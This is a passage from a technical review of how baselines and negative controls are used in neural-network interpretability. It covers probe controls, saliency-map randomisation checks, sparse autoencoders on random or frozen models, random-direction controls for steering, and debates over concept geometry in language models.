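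### Which control is better evidence?

Suppose a probe is accurate on a trained network. The table shows what each control would return under four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Shuffled labels | Control task | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training made the network compute the property | Chance | Low for a restricted probe, higher for a flexible one | Well below the trained network |
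| The property is readable from the input | Chance | Low for a restricted probe, higher for a flexible one | Close to the trained network |
| The probe memorises inputs that recur | Chance | High | High, often close to the trained network |
| Information about the test labels leaks into training | Above chance, if the shuffle preserves the leak | Higher than without the leak | Higher than without the leak |

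Of the three controls, probing a random network best tests the claim researchers usually want to make, that training led the network to represent something. Shuffled labels and control tasks give the same results whether the network computed the property or it was already predictable from the input words. Control tasks are better for finding out whether the probe memorises, and shuffled labels are useful mainly for finding leaks.

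Higher probe accuracy on the trained network than on the random one is not conclusive on its own, because training can also make words easier to recognise, which helps a probe that memorises. Running the control task on both networks tests for this effect. In the GPT-2 experiments by Li, Cotterell and Sachan described earlier, training raised a linear probe's accuracy by 51 points on real tags but only 13 points on random ones, so better word recognition is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

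The two controls conflicted most clearly in the same experiments. The prompting probe looked worst on selectivity but best on the random-network control, perhaps only because it could not be trained on a random network.

Voita and Titov also used both controls on ELMo, though with different datasets and probes. For the trained first layer, accuracy was only a few points higher than under either control. Probes scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, and 97.8% on the trained network against 95.7% on the randomised one. Description length differed more, especially for random tags, which took 5.5 times as many bits as real ones (470,000 against 85,000). The randomised network took only 1.3 times as many bits as the trained one (273,000 against 209,000). These results are compatible because the probe relied on regularities rather than a memorised list, and many of those regularities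 were available from the word vectors and random mixing.

On ELMo's word vectors alone, the control task was easier than the real one, with an accuracy of 96.3% against 93.7%. A word's random tag never changes, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on context that these vectors don't include. The real task still had the shorter description length, at 163,000 bits against 267,000. But when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, one of the two versions of description length was shorter for the randomised second layer than for the trained one, although the trained layer was more accurate.

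*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* shows that the choice of control changes how large an effect seems. On CHB-MIT, a dataset of recordings from people with epilepsy, the pretrained model REVE had an AUROC of 0.793. That is 0.29 above the 0.5 expected with shuffled labels, but only 0.10 above the average of three random versions of the model, which scored between 0.687 and 0.696. On CAUEEG, another clinical dataset, the random versions did better than the pretrained model. The paper concludes that the benefit of pretraining depends on the task.

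### Readable information may go unused

None of the three controls shows that a network uses the probed property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which probes recovered information that a network had inherited from its word vectors but did not need for its task. Marks's XOR is a possible example in a large language model. Probes read it almost perfectly from the trained LLaMA but not from the scrambled one, yet predicting text does not obviously require knowing whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present. To find out whether the model uses the XOR, one would have to change the part of the activations that encodes it and see whether the output changes.

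## Random weights as a test of attribution maps and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also use random networks to test methods that produce explanations rather than accuracy scores. If a method explains a network that has learned nothing just as convincingly as a trained one, its explanation of the trained network is suspect. Most of these tests concern attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer, and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) introduced in the first section.

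### Maps that stay the same when the weights change

The simplest attribution map is the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have devised many alternatives. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients backwards through the network as usual, but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, the nonlinearity that sets negative activations to zero. The result often looks like a clean outline of the object. GradCAM combines the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, into a coarse map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps pixel by pixel.

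Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector also produces clean outlines without using a network. To find out which methods behave like edge detectors, they replaced a network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. In the main version of the test, they randomized the weights from the output layer down to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. They scored the similarity of the maps with rank correlations and with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look.

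Gradient and GradCAM maps changed as layers were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the two guided methods' maps identical for early layers. With their own code, Guided Backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomised the last layer, which determines the network's answer.

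For some methods, the result depended on the similarity measure. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and integrated gradients does something similar with an average of gradients. After randomisation, these maps still looked like the original bird. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included them. The bird remains visible because both formulas include the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so the product there is also zero, and the digit's shape appears even if the gradient is pure noise.

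Adebayo and colleagues also retrained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared their attribution maps with those of normally trained networks. Unlike the shuffled-label probes described earlier, this control has no predetermined outcome, because the maps may or may not change even though the retrained network necessarily performs at chance on new images. Gradient maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit as relevant.

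### Why relevance scores forget the answer

Sixt and colleagues found that many more methods fail. They studied methods that send a relevance score backwards from the output to the pixels using modified rules instead of the gradient's, such as Guided Backpropagation, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. Of the modified-rule methods they tested, only DeepLIFT passed.

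Several of these methods pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C=c\gamma^\top$. For any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv=c\,(\gamma^\top v)$$

The bracket is a single number, so the result always points along $c$. The vector $v$, which specifies the class to explain, affects only the map's size and sign.

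Two units are enough to show this. Suppose every layer uses the matrix

$$A=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and that relevance starts as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After one layer the scores are (0.667, 0.333) and (0.333, 0.667), which still differ clearly. After five layers they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the map for "cat" is nearly the same as the map for "dog".

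The same thing happened in VGG-16, a standard image classifier. A common version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. Sixt and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by passing two random relevance vectors back through the trained network. For most of the methods, the cosine similarity between the two results rose to at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient-times-input in simple networks, both of which allow negative contributions. The proof doesn't cover every failing method. The evidence for PatternAttribution is partly experimental, and Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, which is that its extra step is nonlinear.

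The 2025 paper *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* argues that these maps represent the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than scoring each pixel's importance, and that random weights don't disrupt the process that produces them. Even if this is right, a map that looks the same for trained and random weights cannot show what training changed.

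### Noise always passes

A method that ignores the network and returns fresh random noise each time will pass the test perfectly, because its maps before and after randomisation will be unrelated. In Adebayo and colleagues' example of a linear model, the gradient of $w\cdot x$ is $w$, so the map for a model with random weights is white noise. That map is correct, because the model does depend on the pixels in a random way, but a method that returned noise for every model would get the same test result.

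Failing the randomisation test is stronger evidence than passing it, as the likelihood ratio from the first section shows. Suppose that 95% of correct maps and 80% of incorrect ones would change after randomisation. For a researcher who starts at even odds, a map that changes, and so passes, raises the probability that it is correct to only 54%, while one that doesn't change lowers it to 20%.

Noise also distorts rankings. Suppose a map is the sum of an edge pattern, which never changes, and noise of equal variance, which is drawn independently each time. The maps before and after randomisation then have a correlation of 0.5. Tripling the variance of the noise lowers the correlation to 0.25, which improves the score even though the map is worse. Binder, Weber and colleagues made this criticism in 2023, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep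 Neural Network Explanations*, and showed that uninformative maps easily do well on the test if their pixels don't vary together.

A map can also change without becoming any more faithful. Some researchers combine two LRP rules, one equivalent to gradient-times-input for the final layers and another for the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the weights of VGG-16 changed these maps, but mostly by rescaling regions of the same underlying picture. The final layers could brighten or darken an area but couldn't highlight different details within it.

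Some papers still conclude too much from passing the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on maps from its own image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

### When a correct map should stay the same

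A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, but it can also mislead. Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising a network from the top down leaves the lower layers' activations unchanged, and that large activations will probably still matter most. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and the layer above gives each an independent Gaussian weight. The larger channel contributes more to the output in about 94% of random draws. A correct map should therefore usually highlight it both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the maps is not evidence against the method.

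Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made a related objection about the images. Each image in MNIST contains only a handwritten digit, so a random network that responds to its input at all may respond mainly to the digit. A map of the trained network should highlight the digit too. The two maps would then agree even if the attribution method were perfect. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object.

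They treated the test as an attempt to measure the causal effect of training on the map. The task influences both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $S(x;M')$ is the map for a random network, and $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

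Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group of classes. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network. In a random network, and in one not trained on this task, both methods highlighted both photographs, so Guided Backpropagation passed the random-weights test.

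This result is compatible with that of Sixt and colleagues, because the experiments test different claims. Sixt and colleagues randomised the final layers first and found that the map hardly depended on them. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks. A map that doesn't depend on the final layers can still change if training on a new task alters the earlier ones. Their experiment refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is no better than an edge detector on any task, but it doesn't show that the method explains a network's choice between two classes, which depends on the final layers.

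Their evidence also consists of example maps rather than similarity scores. They conclude only that there is no reason to prefer one method when both pass, and that the test may be too weak to rank methods at all. Their designed tasks are more useful than the comparison with random weights, because the researcher knows which photograph a correct map should highlight.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the original test in two ways. The first version averages maps over slightly perturbed inputs before comparing them, so that a noisy method no longer gains from its noise. The second measures each map's complexity instead of comparing maps directly, and a method passes if complexity rises after randomising all the weights. A method that always returns noise fails this version because its maps are equally complex before and after. A method can still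 pass with a map that highlights the wrong pixels.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs raise a similar question. An SAE's dictionary can contain tens of thousands of entries, called latents, each with its own direction and activation on every token. Researchers cannot inspect them all, so they use automatic interpretability scores. A language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes a description, such as "words about economic growth". A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active, and the score measures how well it predicts.

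Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores depend on training. They used language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual streams of several versions of each:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before training.
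- A copy with new Gaussian weights throughout, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- A similar copy that kept the trained matrices for converting tokens into vectors and back.
- The trained model with a fresh random vector for each token every time it appeared.

They scored 100 latents per SAE with a method called fuzzing, in which a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks match the latent's activity. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's scores overlapped with those of the random models. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased. Standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations were also often similar for trained and random models.

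Scores stayed near chance when every token got a fresh vector. The model no longer received any consistent information about its input, so this result was guaranteed and is not evidence about training. It does show that the scoring method can give low scores.

Random models score well because they still represent a given token consistently, as the previous section explained. One latent from a completely randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". An accurate description only needed to name the token, but the language model described the latent as active on nouns for people or entities with authority.

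Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models. It was lower in random models and didn't rise in the same way. In random models, latents with higher entropy also tended to have worse interpretability scores. Only trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

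A simple additional measurement therefore reveals a difference that average interpretability scores do not. The scores also did not reflect large differences between SAEs. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active latents per token. These reconstructed activations much less accurately than the normal SAEs but had similar interpretability scores.

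They used one family of models, one main dataset and one language model to write descriptions, and repeated the analysis with five random seeds only for the smallest model. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model, not that SAEs fail to find them.

### A benchmark that mostly favours the trained model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *SAEBench*, using more kinds of evaluation. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-1B, before and after the model itself was trained. The SAEs on the trained model did significantly better on most metrics that use human-labelled concepts. Their automatic interpretability scores were only slightly higher, in line with Heap and colleagues' result, although the scoring method differed.

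Some of the gap comes from the models rather than the SAEs. Probes on the full residual stream were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so an SAE on the random model starts with less accessible information. It is fairer to compare each SAE with the activations it was trained on. On the random model, the SAEs detected concepts about as well as individual residual-stream values did, or worse.

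Targeted probe perturbation was an exception, with higher scores on the random model. This metric starts with a probe for each of several classes, such as reviews of musical instruments or of electronics. It then switches off the latents most relevant to one class. The score is high if that class's probe becomes less accurate and the others don't.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the scores aren't comparable across models because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. This justifies caution but doesn't explain the direction of the result, since a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose. The result may instead occur because single-token latents separate the classes. A latent for "guitar" would matter for musical instruments and hardly at all for electronics. If so, the metric rewards simple features in this case, and the score doesn't show that the SAE has found learned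 concepts.

Other metrics can't be used on a random model. One tests whether an SAE can remove dangerous biological knowledge while preserving other knowledge, but a random model has no knowledge to remove. Another looks for latents that represent a word's first letter, which requires a model that predicts the letter accurately. A third measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, but a random model predicts text very badly with either. When a random-network baseline fails one of these tests, the failure isn't evidence about the SAE's quality, because no SAE could have passed.

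### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is on a given token, and a decoder, which holds each latent's direction. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two ordinary trained language models, and compared them with three restricted versions:

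- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns.

Their abstract says that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. However, no single baseline achieved all of these results. The table gives averages over three runs for one SAE design on layer 12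 of Gemma:

| Version | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder is best at concept detection but worst at editing, and the reverse is nearly true of the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder in this table depends partly on the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Its directions therefore tend to lie along those in which the activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell to 0.430 and concept detection to 0.669.

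The baseline for concept detection is also higher than the 0.5 expected from guessing. An SAE with 73,728 latents offers many chances to find one that happens to correlate with a concept. Karvonen and colleagues reported a score of about 0.65 on the same layer when they used the residual stream's own values instead of latents. Compared with that score, the fully trained SAE is about 0.07 higher, the frozen decoder about 0.04 higher, and the soft-frozen decoder barely higher at all.

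Many of the gaps are also statistically significant. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times on each metric, across two SAE designs and three model layers. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on concept detection and 20 on causal editing. Each version had only three runs, so the other comparisons may have missed real differences and don't show that the versions are equal.

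The editing comparisons are less informative than their number suggests. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. None of the SAEs edited facts well there, so the frozen ones had little room to score worse than the trained ones.

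### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

In six comparisons of causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder was never significantly worse than the fully trained SAE. The other baselines were significantly worse in 20 of 24 comparisons. So the argument that editing doesn't require learned directions depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, whose directions are partly learned.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts at the unit vector $d_0$ and the feature it ought to represent is a unit vector $u$ at right angles to $d_0$. The SAE can move the latent to

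$$d=0.8\,d_0+0.6\,u$$

This vector still has length 1, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, and its cosine similarity is 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between random directions is typically about 0.02, so 0.6 is roughly 29 times the typical value, and no untrained direction would come close to it.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed through "vanishingly small adjustments" to random directions. The calculation shows that the SAE can't closely match an arbitrary feature, but it doesn't rule out the partial match above. They chose 0.8 partly because an ordinary SAE's directions still had about that similarity to their starting points after 10% of training,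 when explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore more like the decoder of an SAE early in training than like a random decoder.

They also tried stricter limits. Adding the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which can't turn at all, gives a series from more freedom to less:

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest possible similarity to a feature at right angles | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
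|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance and editing scores get worse as the directions can turn less. The differences between the first few editing scores are within the variation between runs, but the drop to 0.562 is larger. This suggests that learned directions help with editing, and that a small amount of turning provides much of the benefit. Concept detection shows no such trend.

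Concept detection and automatic interpretability use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their good scores on these metrics don't show that random features are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Fully trained latents averaged 0.90.

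Korznikov and colleagues tested feature recovery more directly, using artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When all directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions; one found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language models, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right features, although real features may be correlated in ways this data lacks.

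### Matching the baseline to the claim

Each of these baselines can refute a claim that some result requires training. They differ in which part lacks training, and so in which claims they can refute:

| Baseline | Claim it can refute | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map with random weights | This map depends on what the randomised layers learned | The map highlights the right pixels |
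| SAE on a random transformer | A high score means the transformer learned the features | The SAE on the trained transformer found learned features |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | A high score requires learned directions | The score requires learned activation patterns |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | A high score requires learned encoder weights | The score requires learned directions |
| SAE with a soft-frozen decoder | A high score requires directions to turn by more than 37 degrees | The score requires learned directions |

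These SAE baselines mostly compare averages over many latents, so they can't show whether a particular latent represents something the model learned. A researcher who claims that a latent represents deception, for example, could check whether it activates on deceptive statements that share no distinctive words. A latent that only detects a token would fail this test, even with a perfect automatic interpretability score.

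## Random directions as controls for steering, ablation and geometry

Researchers often claim that a single direction in a network's activation space represents a concept such as honesty, and test this by changing activations along it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to each activation vector to see whether the model behaves differently. Ablation removes each vector's component along the direction to see whether a behaviour disappears. The usual negative control repeats the experiment with a random direction, which should have no effect. Random directions rarely have an effect in a large model, so many directions pass this test even though they represent something other than the claimed concept.

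### Random directions in many dimensions

If a unit vector $u$ is drawn uniformly at random in $d$ dimensions, its squared components add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. Its squared cosine with any fixed direction also averages $1/d$. The cosine itself averages zero, because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Measurements are consistent with this formula. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.014 for the cosine between random directions and a steering vector in Qwen3-14B, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.02 for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

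A random direction also carries little of the variation in the activations. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the variance along $u$ averages

$$\mathbb{E}[u^\top\Sigma u]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d}$$

The total variance is the trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, so a random direction accounts for $1/d$ of it on average, or 0.024% with 4,096 dimensions. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared a direction fitted to annotated scores with 500 random directions in five sets of representations. The fitted direction accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, while the random ones averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. The fitted direction exceeded all 500 random directions in every set, but many directions computed from the activations would do the same, whatever they represent.

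Removing a random direction leaves a model's activations almost unchanged. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a language model showed the behaviour under study in 21 of 50 completions in the first half of the experiment and 23 of 50 in the second. With a random direction removed at all 80 layers, the counts were 19 and 23. The wording still changed in 42 completions in the first half and 44 in the second, which the paper takes as evidence that the control was not inert. However, a tiny numerical change can alter one word, and every later word depends on it, so changed wording does not show that the control disturbed the model as much as removing the fitted direction did.

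The paper describes its random direction as having equal norm, or length. Matching the length cannot make an ablation fairer, because ablation replaces an activation vector $h$ with $h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v$, where $\hat v$ always has length 1. The fairness of the comparison depends on how much of the activations lies along each direction.

In steering, length does matter, and a random direction of equal length can rule out that any push of that size would have the same effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered a Qwen model from English towards Chinese. Chinese characters made up 99.4% of the output with the language direction and 2.7% with a random one. When steering from Chinese towards English, they made up 0.1% with the language direction and 86.6% with a random one. This is good evidence, because a general disturbance is unlikely to make a model write in Chinese. The control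 is weaker for outcomes such as accuracy, which many kinds of disturbance could change.

### A false claim that passes the control

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions. Ten orthogonal directions each carry 5% of the variance, and the other 4,086 share the remaining half equally. The ten strong directions track features such as topic and text length, and none is related to honesty. A researcher mistakes the text-length direction for an honesty direction and removes it while the model sorts true statements from false ones. Suppose also that accuracy falls by one percentage point for each 1% of variance removed, whatever the direction, because later layers receive increasingly unusual inputs.

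| Direction removed | Variance removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text length, mislabelled "honesty" | 5% | 5 points |
| Random, all directions equally likely | 0.024% on average | 0.02 points |
| Random, with the same covariance as the activations | About 2.5% on average | About 2.5 points |
| Random combination of the ten strong directions | 5% | 5 points |

If the researcher tries 500 ordinary random directions, none will come near 5 points. The p-value from the first section is then 1/501, or 0.002, which supports a false claim. *Refit the Probe* also used 500 random baselines in its ablations and matched the number of directions it removed, but that does not match the variance. In the example, only the last row of the table matches the variance, and it shows that the effect of the supposed honesty direction is not unusual.

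Equal-length steering has a similar problem. For a small push of length $c$ along a unit vector $v$, the change in a behaviour score $s$ is approximately

$$\Delta s\approx c\,\|\nabla s\|\cos(v,\nabla s)$$

where $\nabla s$ is the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest. With 4,096 dimensions, a vector whose cosine with $\nabla s$ is only 0.1 has an effect 6.4 standard deviations above the average random direction. A vector for formal language that slightly raises the chance of a refusal could therefore pass as a "refusal direction".

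*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports steering two models with function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a particular task. In Qwen, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. The random control alone would have suggested that the effect was task-specific, but three other structured directions of the same length scored between 0.612 and 0.665. In Llama, the target vector scored 0.824 and its four comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect there did depend on the task vector.

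Vectors computed by the same method can also be far from orthogonal. Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, computed steering vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism in a Qwen model, and their pairwise cosines were between 0.74 and 0.87. Some of this alignment may come from the method, which subtracts the activations for the same neutral prompt each time. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) argues that significant alignment between high-dimensional vectors reflects genuine structure in the data rather than chance, but if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $b$ have equal length and are mutually orthogonal, $x_1-b$ and $x_2-b$ have a cosine of 0.5 solely because they share $-b$. An empathy vector mislabelled "accountability" would probably still beat every random direction in a test of accountability.

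### Do language models arrange concepts at right angles?

Near-orthogonality is the default, so finding it between two concepts is weak evidence of anything. This was the issue in a dispute over *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which studied unembedding vectors. A language model has one unembedding vector for each token. The model's last step takes the dot product of each one with the final activation vector, and a larger product makes that token more likely to come next.

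Park and colleagues first whitened the unembedding vectors. Whitening subtracts the mean and applies a linear map that makes the variance equal to 1 in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each of more than 900 concepts from the tokens that belong to it, and made two main predictions:

- The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". The reasoning is that making a model more likely to mention an animal shouldn't change the odds of a mammal relative to other animals.
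- The vectors for $k$ categories that the model can vary freely form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

Both patterns held in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". They found the same patterns in these categories and with untrained, random unembedding vectors.

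When a model has as many dimensions as tokens, whitening puts all the token vectors at right angles to each other, whatever the original vectors were. The $n$ whitened vectors form the rows of a square matrix $G$. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, which matters little when $n$ is large, whitening makes $G^\top G=nI$. Because $G$ is square, $GG^\top=nI$ as well. The entries of $GG^\top$ are the dot products between tokens, so the dot product of any two different tokens is zero.

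Any hierarchy of categories then satisfies the first prediction. Scale the token vectors to length 1, and let a parent category contain $N$ tokens and a child category some of the same tokens. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then

$$v_{\text{child}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}}=\frac1N=v_{\text{parent}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}}$$

so $(v_{\text{child}}-v_{\text{parent}})\cdot v_{\text{parent}}=0$. For example, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* invents a category "blegg" for the letters a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" for the letter a. With six letters, the averages are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), which is at right angles to "blegg".

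Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't put all of them at right angles. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of about 0.02, so the result still holds approximately for made-up categories. The simplex prediction is even easier to satisfy, because any three points not on one line form a triangle, and any four not in one plane form a tetrahedron. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still presents a triangle of three languages and a tetrahedron of four as support for the theory.

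### The reply, and a better control

Kiho Park replied to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter version of the critique. He agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new ones in a revised paper. He disputed the claim that "joy" and "sadness" were orthogonal, because the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine with the vector for sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. Park and colleagues' theory predicts a positive cosine for two concepts with a common parent, since both vectors contain the parent's vector, whereas the critics had expected opposites to have a negative cosine.

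One of the new baselines replaces each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosines were then far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high-dimensional geometry alone does not explain the right angles. They are correct, but no experiment was necessary. If a child vector $z$ and an unrelated vector $p$ have equal length and are at right angles, then

$$\cos(z-p,\;p)=\frac{z\cdot p-\|p\|^2}{\|z-p\|\,\|p\|}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.71$$

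The difference $z-p$ contains $-p$, so it can't be at right angles to $p$. An untrained model would give the same result, so this baseline doesn't show that training produced the geometry.

Another baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. The right angles survived, as the critics would predict, because the child's tokens were still among the parent's. Park and colleagues then broke this overlap by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of tokens. If the shuffled vectors are roughly at right angles and a parent has $r$ times as many tokens as its child, the expected cosine is

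$$-\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{r-0.4}}$$

For a parent three times as large, this is −0.19, which is consistent with the cosines of around −0.2 that the shuffled vectors gave. The real vectors gave cosines close to zero.

This comparison is informative because the real vectors could have behaved like the shuffled ones. They didn't, because different samples of animal words yield nearly the same "animal" vector. In a related test, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The held-out words scored close to 1 with the real vectors and close to 0 with the shuffled ones.

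The critics were therefore right about the simplices and about the original evidence for right angles. The revised experiments show that trained unembedding vectors group related words together and that the right angles don't depend on reusing the same tokens. But these experiments cover only the model's last step, and their results depend on whitening, without which the cosines moved away from zero.

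### When the baseline contains the original activation

Subtraction also caused problems in research on sensitive directions. Experiments in this area push an activation vector along some direction and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If a network computes with particular directions, pushes along them should change the probabilities more than pushes along random directions.

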